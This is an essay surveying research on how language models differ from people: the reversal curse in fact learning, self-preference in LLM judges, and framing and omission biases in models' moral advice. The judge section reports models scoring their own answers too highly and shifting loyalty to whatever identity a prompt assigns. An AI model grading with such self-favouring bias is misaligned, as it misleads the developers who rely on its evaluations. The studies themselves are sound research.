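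A model that fails to produce the correct name might still assign it a higher probability than other names. To check, the researchers compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the same set. In most runs, the odds against each name were tens of thousands to one, and none of the twelve runs showed a reliable difference. This test gives no evidence that learning the fact in one direction taught the model anything in the other.

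The failure disappears when the fact is in the prompt. After three worked examples, GPT-3 models with as few as 350 million weights reversed a statement in the prompt 97% to 100% of the time. These models could therefore reverse a statement, but not one stored only in their weights.

Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it gave the right name 79% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother. When they asked it for a child of each parent it had named, it succeeded 33% of the time. The real gap is wider than the difference between 79% and 33%, because the 33% covers only the 1,573 pairs that GPT-4 had supplied itself, on which its forward score is 100% by construction. The scoring was also generous, since one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success.

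The cause of this gap is less certain than in the experiment with invented facts. Post-training may have made GPT-4 reluctant to discuss private people, although pretrained Llama models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child. Outsiders also don't know which sentences GPT-4 was trained on, and Berglund and colleagues suspect that few of those sentences mention the parent first. They call their conclusions from this experiment tentative.

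### Why the learning goes one way

Next-token training explains much of this. Training a network on "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" raises P(title | name), the probability of the title after the name. The network has to predict the name only from whatever came before the sentence, never from the title, so nothing directly raises P(name | title).

One can work this through in a very small network. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, summarise a 2024 proof by Hanlin Zhu and colleagues about a network with a single layer. It has one weight for how strongly A suggests B and a separate weight for how strongly B suggests A. Suppose there are 100 possible answers, each with a score of 0, and the network turns scores into probabilities by

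P(answer) = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all answers

Each answer then starts with a probability of 0.01. If training on "A is B" raises the score of B after A to 10, the probability of B after A rises above 0.99. The score of A after B stays at 0, so its probability stays at 0.01. The proof shows that with further training the forward probability approaches 1, while the reverse probability never rises above chance.

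Berglund and colleagues suggest that training a many-layered network on "A is B" changes its representation of A to include information about B. The update may not add information about A to the representation of B, because it depends only on the error in predicting B from A. Berglund and colleagues also cite Grosse and colleagues, who estimated how much individual training passages influence a model's predictions. Passages with A before B had far more influence on predicting B from A than passages with B before A.

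Another possible explanation is that models do not understand how relations reverse, for example that if A is B's father then B is A's son. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tested this by training small networks from scratch on invented families. For some families, the text said who was whose father but never who was whose son. Under the best conditions, the networks still answered "Who is the son of A?" correctly more than 95% of the time. This requires learning how "father" and "son" are related, but the son's name still comes after the father's, as it did in training. Accuracy fell substantially when a question required the opposite order, which suggests that the networks had learned the relation but had trouble using it against the order of the text.

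### Removing the failure

The simplest remedy is to add the reversed sentences to the training data, though someone has to write them. Another is to train the model to fill in blanks anywhere in a passage. Given "____ composed *Abyssal Melodies*", such a model must predict the name from the title, which is the direction that next-token training omits. Masked diffusion models are trained this way and also generate text by filling in blanks in any order, and they show a much weaker reversal curse.

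Jeon and colleagues point out that this explanation is incomplete. In training, the blank comes before the title, but in a reversed question such as "*Abyssal Melodies* is by ____" it comes after. They show for a one-layer network how learning can carry over from one position to the other. The support that a word B gives to filling the blank with A is

support = α × Y

where Y is how strongly B suggests A, and α is how much attention the blank pays to B. Y is the same wherever B stands. Filling in the first kind of blank raises Y, and the second kind uses the same Y. The attention α does depend on position, but the researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, its underlying scores in the two arrangements tend to rise and fall together. Two large masked diffusion models behaved as the theory predicts, although the proof itself covers only one layer.

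Networks that predict from left to right can also learn to reverse facts. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion weights on 100 made-up couples. When it was trained only on sentences such as "The husband of Alice is Bob", it answered none of the reversed questions. When the training data also included sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which contain no new information, it answered about half of them correctly, even though no training sentence put Bob's name before Alice's.

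But the method is fragile. Accuracy was close to 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers, and only about 10% when they were three-token names. A plainer sentence, "The name of Alice is Alice", did not work at all. The model also learned to copy the name in the question, and sometimes replied that Bob's wife was Bob. Even so, the result is evidence against the view that a left-to-right model must see the reversed fact in training before it can answer.

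Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, conjecture that transformers fail because they do not bind information about a concept together properly, which makes their representations of it inconsistent and entangled with those of other concepts. They report that a different network design overcame the reversal curse without reversed data or fill-in-the-blank training, and that adding special memory layers improved it further. This does not rule out the simpler explanation from next-token prediction, since both could contribute.

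If one of these remedies lets a model answer in both directions, the model might have one fact that it can use either way, or two facts that happen to agree. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) investigated which in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. On Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, two training methods that involved blanks reached 86.4% and 45.0% accuracy on reversed questions, while ordinary next-token training stayed near zero. Accuracy fell to 0% if the researchers never blanked out the name that the reversed question asks for. The models therefore had to practise predicting that name from some part of the fact.

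The researchers then compared the network's internal states when it recalled a fact and when it recalled the reverse. If both drew on a single stored fact, the two states should be closer to each other than to those of unrelated facts, but they remained far apart. A simple classifier also could not reliably distinguish the step between a fact and its reverse from the step between that fact and another one. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models had probably stored two separate entries, like a phone book sorted by name and another sorted by number. Their analysis covers small models and few facts, and it would miss a more complicated connection between the two entries. Still, it shows why correct answers in both directions don't establish that a model has the kind of unified knowledge we assume in a person.

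### Recall and recognition in stronger models

An invented fact that appears in only one order is an extreme case. Well-known facts appear on the internet in many wordings, and Berglund and colleagues expected this to often hide the problem. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how much of it remains, testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model had learned each fact by giving it the passage up to the point where the fact would be completed, with or without an added question, and seeing if it could supply the missing part. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had learned 95% to 98% of the facts.

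The researchers then asked about the facts without the passage. A direct question asks for the item that came second in the original text, such as where Oasis played their first gig. A reverse question asks for the item that came first, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Among facts it had learned, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reverse ones correctly without reasoning first. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions.

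A gap of 9 points is far smaller than the one in the original experiment. Many of these facts probably appeared in both orders in the training text, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that newer models learn facts in both directions. But the reversal curse now has a modest effect on questions people are likely to ask. Whether a fact is obscure matters more. Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6% of the facts it had learned from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited.

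The reverse deficit disappeared when the questions were multiple choice. Nine models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it.

Models may instead succeed here because the options in a multiple-choice question include the correct answer. Once "Oasis" is in the prompt, a model that has learned only that Oasis played first at the Boardwalk can recall that fact from the name and match it to the question, without any link from the Boardwalk to Oasis. The earlier test for whether a model had learned a fact does not rule this out, because it only required the model to complete the fact in the original order.

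Reasoning before answering helped more on the reverse questions. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. Across models built to reason at length, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts a model had learned but could not recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of the facts it had not learned. Calderon and colleagues therefore think reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has already stored. It could list several Manchester bands and check each one, which would turn a recall question into a recognition question.

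People can do the same. Most of us have found a name that was on the tip of our tongue by going through related names, and it is usually easier to recognise an answer than to produce it. Calderon and colleagues note these parallels without claiming that the processes are the same. The parallels make recall in strong models seem closer to human recall than the experiments on invented facts suggested, but they do not show whether a person would have needed the extra step for facts as simple as these.

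### People and models learn the same ranking

The most direct comparison comes from Han and McClelland's *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (2025). People and models learned an invented ranking of five famous Americans by chess ability. They judged whether sentences such as "Lincoln is better at chess than Einstein" were true or false, then saw the correct answer. They learned only about neighbours in the ranking, and each pair of names always appeared in the same order. The test included the same pairs in the opposite order, and pairs further apart in the ranking, which require combining several sentences.

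The researchers recruited 72 people and kept the 54 who got at least 80% of the sentences right by the end of the learning stage. They also fine-tuned three models, DeepSeek 67B and two versions of Llama with 70 billion weights. Half of the rankings put Einstein above Elvis Presley, as most people would expect, and the other half put him below. The models learned the original sentences perfectly, and the people got about 97% of them right. On reversed sentences, people remained accurate while all three models fell to chance, which is 50% on a true-or-false test. The table gives accuracy over the whole test, including the learned sentences.

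| | Einstein above Presley | Presley above Einstein |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuned models | 78.5% | 72.8% |

The order of prediction does not fully explain this failure, because both names were in the question and the models did not have to produce one. They seem to have learned which sentences were true without learning much about how the two people compared. The failure also makes it harder to generalise from Calderon and colleagues' finding that models can recognise a fact in reverse. Their models had probably been trained on each fact in a variety of texts, whereas Han and McClelland's had learned ten sentences by repetition.

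Some participants did better than others, apparently because of how they organised the information. After the test, 29 of the 54 reported that they had kept an explicit ranking in mind to a large degree during learning, although nobody had told them to. They were about 10 percentage points more accurate than the others. They were especially good at comparing people who were not neighbours in the ranking, and took about as long on these comparisons as on the sentences they had learned. The other participants took longer over reversed sentences, as one would expect if they recalled the original sentence and worked out the answer from it.

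People gave these ratings after the test, so learning the material well may have made it easier to form a ranking, rather than the ranking improving their answers. But the researchers could test the effect of a ranking in models by putting one in the prompt. Given A > B > C > D > E, the newer Llama model answered almost perfectly. When the prompt instead contained all the individual sentences, the models did better than after fine-tuning but still worse than people. Han and McClelland conclude that people form useful representations on their own, while the models could use one but did not build it.

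How fair this comparison is depends on what fine-tuning corresponds to in people. Participants took the test soon after learning, with only some arithmetic questions in between, and five names in order are easy to keep in mind. Their task was perhaps closer to reading the answer from a prompt than to recalling it from long-term memory. The models also learned through one method of fine-tuning, on very few sentences, which may not resemble how they learned facts in pretraining. Still, the people had to work out the ranking themselves, and the models did not match them even with every sentence in the prompt.

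### Do people learn in both directions?

Some people responded to the original paper by saying that human memory is one-way too. If you have just read that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, you can say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer is because the sentence is still in your mind. A month from now, you might not remember who she is when someone mentions her name, even if you could still name Tom Cruise's mother. On this view, critics of language models are comparing a person who has just read a fact with a model that has to recall it from its weights.

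People do find some sequences harder backwards. Few can recite the alphabet in reverse without effort, and Berglund and colleagues cite a good deal of research in which people recalled lists less well backwards than forwards. To find the letter before Q, many people recite a few letters forwards until they reach it, much as a model may reason its way to an answer it can't recall directly. But people have practised the alphabet thousands of times in one direction, so it is a poor guide to what happens after reading a single fact.

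Psychologists have studied the simpler case of word pairs for over a century. One theory is that learning the pair "baker, mountain" creates a single link that works both ways. Another is that it creates two links, one in each direction, that can strengthen independently. People could do equally well in both directions under either theory, so Kahana argued in 2002 for looking at individual pairs. If there is a single link, someone who remembers a pair when tested forwards should also remember it when tested backwards. He found that success in one direction predicted success in the other almost perfectly, and others have replicated this result several times.

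Popov, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic knowledge influences whether novel episodic associations are represented symmetrically or asymmetrically*, found that whether practicing a word pair in one direction helps in the other depends on whether the words are related. Participants learned 30 unrelated pairs and 30 related ones, such as "bellhop, hotel", and then took up to eight tests that alternated between the two directions. On unrelated pairs they improved with every test, so practice in one direction seems to have helped the other. On related pairs they improved only from one test to the next in the same direction, which suggests separate links for the two directions.

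Facts are much more like the related pairs, because their two parts mean something together. People may therefore also store "Tom Cruise's mother" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son" separately, as the repaired models in Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiment seem to do. If so, models differ from people in how the two entries arise, not in having two. In Popov and colleagues' experiment, performance on related pairs did not drop when the direction changed, so people already had a usable backward link by the first backward test. They had seen both words on the screen at once, and again after each answer, which may have helped. A model trained on next-token prediction had no usable backward link.

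People may even reverse associations when they should not. In *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training* (2025), Navarro and Wasserman had 60 people learn which of two images went with a third. Some pairings worked only one way. For example, a participant might learn that a pattern was the right choice for an object, but that the object was the wrong choice for the pattern. Someone who automatically reverses associations would be drawn to the wrong answer in the second case. Participants showed this tendency even though the training had discouraged it.

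These experiments were a response to Chartier and Fagot, who had reviewed 37 studies of symmetry in people and concluded that nearly all were flawed, mostly because the images to be paired were on the screen together or the instructions implied that pairs worked both ways. Navarro and Wasserman found that people still reversed the pairings when there was a one-second gap between the images.

Other animals do not usually reverse what they learn. In an earlier version of the experiment, four pigeons showed no sign of reversing the pairings, and demonstrations of symmetry in animals are rare. Some researchers think this ability is uniquely human and helps children learn words, since a child who learns to call a dog "dog" must also be able to find a dog on hearing the word. Pigeons sometimes succeed if they also learn to match each picture to itself. One explanation is that a pigeon otherwise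 treats a picture as two things, depending on whether it is the question or the answer. Similarly, in Ma and colleagues' remedy, sentences that led from Alice back to Alice helped a language model to reverse facts. The resemblance may be a coincidence, but it suggests that failing to reverse is common among systems that learn by association, and that people are unusual.

Another defence of the models is that ordinary sentences are rarely reversible. "Paris is a city in France" is natural, but "A city in France is Paris" is not, and a writer describing Tom Cruise has a reason to mention his mother that a writer describing her may not have to mention him. Coda-Forno and colleagues also acknowledge that a sentence and its reverse can convey different things. A model that predicts text therefore has good reason to give the reverse sentence a lower probability, but this does not explain why learning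 the fact should have no effect on that probability. Berglund and colleagues argue that people often vary the order in which they mention things, so a text that contains "A is B" makes "B is A" more likely than it would be for a random pair. Each of their invented descriptions also identified one person, so a question about who composed *Abyssal Melodies* had a natural answer.

None of the human experiments tests the forum objection directly, because participants learned simple pairs or rankings and answered soon afterwards. One could teach people the facts about invented composers in one order and test their recall and recognition a month later. They would probably do worse in the reverse direction. To match the models, they would have to remember most of the facts in the original direction but do no better than chance in reverse, which seems unlikely given the evidence on word pairs.

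The reversal curse therefore belongs with the quirks that people may share in a much weaker form. It is better evidence against shared cognition than letter counting is, because it concerns how a system stores what it learns rather than how it receives text. It is mainly evidence that models and people learn differently. A model can usually reverse a fact that is in its prompt, so the curse is only weak evidence that models and people reason differently about information they both have in front of them.

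## Do language models prefer their own writing in the way people favour themselves?

Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers, because paying people to read thousands of them is slow and expensive. The grading model, usually called a judge, sometimes has to grade its own answers, and several studies have found that it scores them too highly. Unlike the reversal curse, this resembles a human bias, since authors tend to think well of their own books. The difference is that an author knows which book is hers, while a judge usually isn't told who wrote the answers.

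### Preferring and recognising

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, defined self-preference as a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over texts from other models and from people, and self-recognition as its ability to distinguish its own outputs from those texts. "Self" here means only that the same network wrote the text and judges it, not that the network has an idea of itself. A model can therefore prefer its own outputs without recognising them, much as someone might pick their own forgotten school essay as the best in a pile without realising who wrote it.

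The researchers took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections that included summaries written by people. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model also summarised the articles. Each model then saw two summaries of an article, one of them its own, and had to pick either the better one or the one it had written. Because models often choose by position, the researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. When the order changed, Llama 2 reversed its preference 89% of the time and GPT-4 25%.

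All three models tended to favour their own summaries. This could be good judgment if their summaries were better, but in each pair of models, the rates at which the two preferred their own summaries added up to more than 100%. This means that they disagreed about some summaries, each in its own favour. In an invented example, GPT-4 prefers its own summary to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time. If GPT-3.5 judged in the same way, it would prefer its own 30% of the time. If it prefers its own 60% of the time instead, the total is 130%.

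GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from those written by people. When shown a single summary and asked whether it had written it, GPT-4 almost always answered no, even when it had.

The researchers then used 500 articles to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and both became more than 90% accurate. The better a model was at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was close to a straight line. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as choosing the longer summary or the one with more vowels, fell on the same line. Panickssery and colleagues took this as initial evidence that models prefer their own text because they recognise it.

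Other explanations also fit the results. Fine-tuning taught the models to answer "1" or "2" according to who wrote a summary, and the question about quality had almost the same format, so the models may have kept applying that rule. A feature such as length might also influence both recognition and preference. Panickssery and colleagues reply that a model could use length to recognise its own work, which would make length part of their explanation.

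Preference could also influence recognition. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Davidson and colleagues that found no consistent self-recognition. When asked which text was theirs, the models chose the one they considered best. Such a model would appear to recognise its own text whenever it considered that text the best.

Other tests of recognition have had mixed results. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models whether they had written a text that could have come from any of ten models. Always answering no would be right 90% of the time, and most of the models did worse than that, although they rarely answered yes. They were also close to chance at naming which of the ten had written a text. But *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) cites work by Ackerman and colleagues in which a post-trained Llama 3 model recognised its own text in a variety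 of tasks, while the pretrained version did poorly. Ackerman and colleagues also found a direction in the network's internal state that they could use to make the model claim or deny that it had written a text, regardless of who wrote it. Models therefore seem to have some ability to recognise their own writing, but it is unreliable, so it probably doesn't fully explain self-preference.

### How much of the preference survives better controls

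A judge may choose its own bad answer because it can't tell good answers from bad ones. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this when they repeated four earlier studies, including the one on summaries. On questions where the judge's own answer was worse than its competitor's, they measured how strongly the judge favoured its own answer. They then replaced that answer with one from another model that was also worse than the competitor's, and measured again. If a judge gives its own bad answer a 50% chance of being the better one and another model's bad answer a 45% chance, only 5 points of the apparent bias come from the answer being its own.

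On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference in the earlier studies. GPT-4 had given its own inferior summaries a probability of 49.2% in one collection of articles and 47.2% in the other. With the control, it favoured other models' inferior summaries more than its own, by 17.8 and 22.8 points. The original preference therefore did not replicate, although the test covered only 59 and 104 summaries, and GPT-5 decided which ones were inferior. Some self-preference remained. On MMLU, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points, down from 65.

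Newer models have a clear preference on another measure. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions that practising doctors had submitted to a medical search service. Every model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who had written them. The main measure was

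rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own author

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is 2 places. This compares rankings of the same answer, so a model does not appear biased just because it writes well. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places.

The measure slightly exaggerates the effect. A judge that moves its own answer up must move others down, so each answer also ranks lower with the other judges. If every judge raised its own answer by *d* places, the measure would average 8*d*/7, so 1.22 corresponds to a rise of about 1.07 places. The bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, when the models judged simulated consultations with patients.

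This result is harder to attribute to poor judgment than the ones that Roytburg and colleagues re-examined, because a judge that ranked answers at random would place its own no higher, on average, than anyone else's. But the result does not show that the judges preferred their answers because they had written them. A model writes and judges with the same weights, so if it favours long medical answers that cite many sources, it will write answers like that and rank them highly. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) makes a similar point by comparing such a model to a writer who imitates an admired author and likes the result for its style.

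A model may also fail to notice its own mistakes because whatever caused a mistake also affects its judgment. Similarly, a person who misunderstands a problem will write the wrong program and then approve it, even without favouring their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models to judge answers against requirements that a program could verify, such as whether a piece of code passes a test. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed the failures of unrelated models. For GPT-5 on code, this ratio was about 20. However, 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct, so it may have passed so few of the other models' failures that even a modest error rate on its own code would give a large ratio. On another test, of instructions such as "no commas",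 most of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but the excess was statistically reliable for only two.

### Liking what is familiar

A language model might simply favour text that it finds predictable. Researchers measure predictability with perplexity, which for a text of *n* tokens is

perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a two-token text has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, their product is 0.0625, and the perplexity is the square root of 16, which is 4. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A model writes by picking tokens that it considers likely, so its own text will usually have low perplexity for it. If it also prefers low-perplexity text, it will favour its own writing without recognising it.

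Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed this explanation in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) after testing eight models on conversations in which people had already chosen the better of two replies. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. In one conversation, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4's reply first explained that it could not see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. People and GPT-3.5 preferred the list, but GPT-4 preferred its own reply.

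The researchers then compared the judges' choices with perplexity. Most of the models they could test favoured the reply with lower perplexity, and several did so more strongly than people. When the researchers compared pairs of replies with similar differences in perplexity, most of these models favoured their own replies about as often as those of other models, as one would expect if they were responding to familiarity rather than authorship. The main gap is that the researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the model with the largest self-preference, so the explanation rests on weaker models, some of which had little self-preference.

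*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found a smaller role for perplexity when judges compared answers in different languages. The correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which corresponds to 9% to 16% of the variation. A judge still favoured English over Chinese when the difference in perplexity was the same. The experiment tested preference for a language rather than for a model's own text, but it suggests that perplexity alone is a poor guide to judges' preferences.

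If models favour familiar text, they should also favour text from other models, which tend to write in similar ways. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues had models choose between items such as products and scientific papers, where a person had described one item and a language model the other. The models tended to choose the item that a model had described, and did so more than a small group of people given the same choices. The description need not come from the judging model, so this isn't self-preference in Panickssery and colleagues' sense. Similarly, in the original study of summaries, all three models showed the strongest self-preference when the alternative was a person's summary.

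Yet a preference for model-written text need not come from perplexity or knowledge of who wrote it. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which models' preference for machine-written medical answers depended more on length and wording than on whether the models could tell who wrote them. Some judges gave long answers high scores even when the researchers had paired them with unrelated questions.

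### Changing the label but not the text

An experiment can separate familiarity from believed authorship by keeping a text the same and changing who the judge is told wrote it. Panickssery and colleagues did this with their summaries by swapping the labels that named the model that wrote each one. On one of the two collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred whichever summary carried their own label. The labels made no clear difference for these models on the other collection, or for Llama 2 on either one.

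Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, designed a cleaner test in which the models wrote nothing. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, repeating this 30 times. The models then scored these selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Because every model used the same sentences, none could leave traces of its own style. But their choices were distinctive enough that a simple program could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

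When the selections had no labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own a higher average score than the others'. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored its own selections over a point higher than the rest, but nearly all the other judges also rated them among the best. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

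They then took selections that a judge had scored about equally, some made by the judge itself and some not, and labelled each as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The table gives the average scores.

| Who actually made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

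The label changed the score by over 0.4 points, and the true source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their scores without labels, eight judges raised their scores for selections labelled as their own, and eight lowered them for selections labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for "another language model", so part of the effect may be a bias against language models in general. When the researchers repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points out of 10, although it lowered the feasibility score.

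This is evidence against familiarity as the only cause, since the selections were the same under both labels. It also suggests that a judge's tastes do not always lead it to prefer its own work. They might have done so in the medical study, because the models there wrote full answers and could favour their own way of writing.

Saraf and colleagues, in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), found that the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them, whoever had written the text. Gemini rated its own work harshly when it was correctly labelled, and greatly raised its scores for text labelled "Claude". These results look more like an effect of each model's reputation than of self-preference.

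Ansari and colleagues also revealed the models' names in part of their medical study, and self-preference weakened slightly, by 0.094 places. This seems to conflict with Chae and colleagues' result, but a judge shown a model's name has to recognise it as its own, whereas "your own selection" makes this explicit. Lehr and colleagues found by accident that some models do not correctly identify themselves.

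### Telling a model who it is

Lehr and colleagues studied how models treat their own names rather than their own writing. They gave a model two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of positive and negative words, such as "peace" and "war", and told it to write one of the names after each word. A model scored 100% if it put its own name after every positive word and its rival's after every negative one, and 50% if it showed no preference. On ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o scored 98.4% against Gemini, but through the interface that programmers use, it scored 52.7%.

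The website gives the model hidden instructions that include its name, but the API does not. When asked through the API which version of Claude they were, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both said they were Claude 2.0. The researchers could therefore tell a model, truthfully or falsely, which model it was. The table shows how strongly each model then favoured its real name.

| Model and rival | Told the truth | Told it was the rival |
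|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, against Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o, against Claude | 91.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against GPT | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against Claude | 89.5% | 11.8% |

The preference followed the identity the model was told it had, except in one case, where it almost disappeared but did not reverse. Models even favoured "Kingo", a model the researchers had invented, when told that they were Kingo. The same effect occurred for the companies that made the models and, less consistently, for the companies' chief executives.

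The effect was much smaller in more realistic decisions. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it rated a job applicant who had praised GPT at 5.17 out of 7 and one who had praised Gemini at 4.98. When told it was Gemini, it rated them at 5.05 and 5.12. In 20 of 24 such comparisons, the models rated the option associated with their supposed identity significantly higher.

Lehr and colleagues argue that models have a general association between "self" and "good", which attaches to whatever identity they are given. They think it unlikely that the models are merely playing a role, because telling them to be neutral hardly changed the results. But this does not seem to rule out role-playing. A model that must divide good and bad words between two names has little except its instructions to base its choices on, and someone playing ChatGPT might well favour ChatGPT while claiming to be neutral.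 The models also linked words such as "me" with good words when they had no assigned identity, but people do that too, so the models could have learned the association from human text.

Whichever explanation is right, this is an unusual form of self-preference. It doesn't depend on the model's history or on which network is running, and one sentence in the prompt can transfer it to a competitor. People can change allegiances, but telling someone that they are another person doesn't make them prefer that person's name to their own.

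### What people do

Psychologists have documented many ways in which people favour themselves, and these differ in how much a person has to know. In a 1981 study by Ola Svenson, most drivers rated themselves as safer and more skilful than the typical driver, which cannot be true of most of them. People also tend to rate an object more highly once they own it, even if someone has just given it to them. Both effects require people to know that they are judging themselves or something of theirs.

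The name-letter effect does not seem to require this. People like the letters in their own names more than other people like those letters, usually without noticing the connection. Familiarity might explain part of the effect, because we see our own names so often, and that would resemble the explanation Wataoka and colleagues proposed for models. But the letters matter to a person because of their name, while low-perplexity text need not have any connection with the model that reads it.

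The closest human parallel to the labelling experiments is a 2016 study by Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues. Participants solved reasoning problems and gave an argument for each answer. Later they evaluated arguments that supposedly came from other participants, but one was their own. Among those who did not notice the trick, more than half rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it when their original answer had been wrong, so people examined arguments more carefully when they thought someone else had written them, as well as disliking them more.

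In both experiments, the same content was judged less favourably when it appeared to come from someone else. But the human participants also believed that they had given a different answer, so accepting the argument would have meant changing their minds. A judge in Chae and colleagues' experiment had no earlier answer to defend and no memory of making the selection. Its only information about authorship was the label, so commitment to an earlier view can't explain why its scores changed.

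Believed authorship therefore matters to both people and models, but models also sometimes favour their own writing when nothing in the prompt identifies it. It is hard to tell whether people would do the same, because they usually remember what they have written. A fair test would have people answer questions, wait until they had forgotten their answers, and then rank them among other people's, with the wording changed enough to hide the author. Ansari and colleagues' measure could then be used on both people and models. People would probably rank their own answers somewhat higher than other people would, since most people try to write what they consider a good answer.

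If so, the blind preference would not be unique to models. It would not be strong evidence of shared cognition either, since any system that writes and judges by the same standards might have it. The effect of labels is more like a human bias, but a model could have learned from human text that people speak well of what is theirs. The least human feature seems to be how easily a model's preference shifts to match a new identity. This is evidence about whether models have a stable self to favour more than about how they judge writing.

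## Do models' moral answers depend on the form of the question?

A small change to a moral question can change a language model's advice. Suppose you are on an important call and your roommate is having a serious problem. Someone who thinks you should help will answer yes to "Do you leave the meeting to go and help?" and no to "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" Language models often answer no to both, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, which describes experiments by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*.

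### The same dilemmas for people and models

Cheung and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with people. In the first study, 285 people from a representative American sample answered 22 dilemmas (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). Thirteen set a moral rule against the greater good, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water during a drought. In the second study, they reworded the dilemmas and tested 474 more people. The third study had 491 participants and used everyday stories from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly.

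On the first kind of dilemma, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people, meaning they recommended inaction more often. People have this bias too, since they tend to judge causing harm by acting as worse than allowing equal harm. In *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, Yeung pooled 21 samples of people and found an average effect of 0.80 standard deviations, although individual studies gave mixed results. If the ratings are normally distributed, an effect of that size means that the average person judging a harmful act is harsher than about 79% of people judging the equivalent omission.

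The models were also more altruistic than people on the second kind of dilemma, but this seems partly due to the same bias. 404 Media reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but they chose it 99.25% of the time when it only required leaving things as they were, such as keeping a hated job because it helped others.

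The yes-no bias was smaller in people than in the models. On the Reddit stories, the gap between yes and no averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points across the four models. Most of the models leaned toward "no", so their advice could change when the question was worded the other way. Cheung and colleagues named GPT-4o as an exception in an earlier version of the paper.

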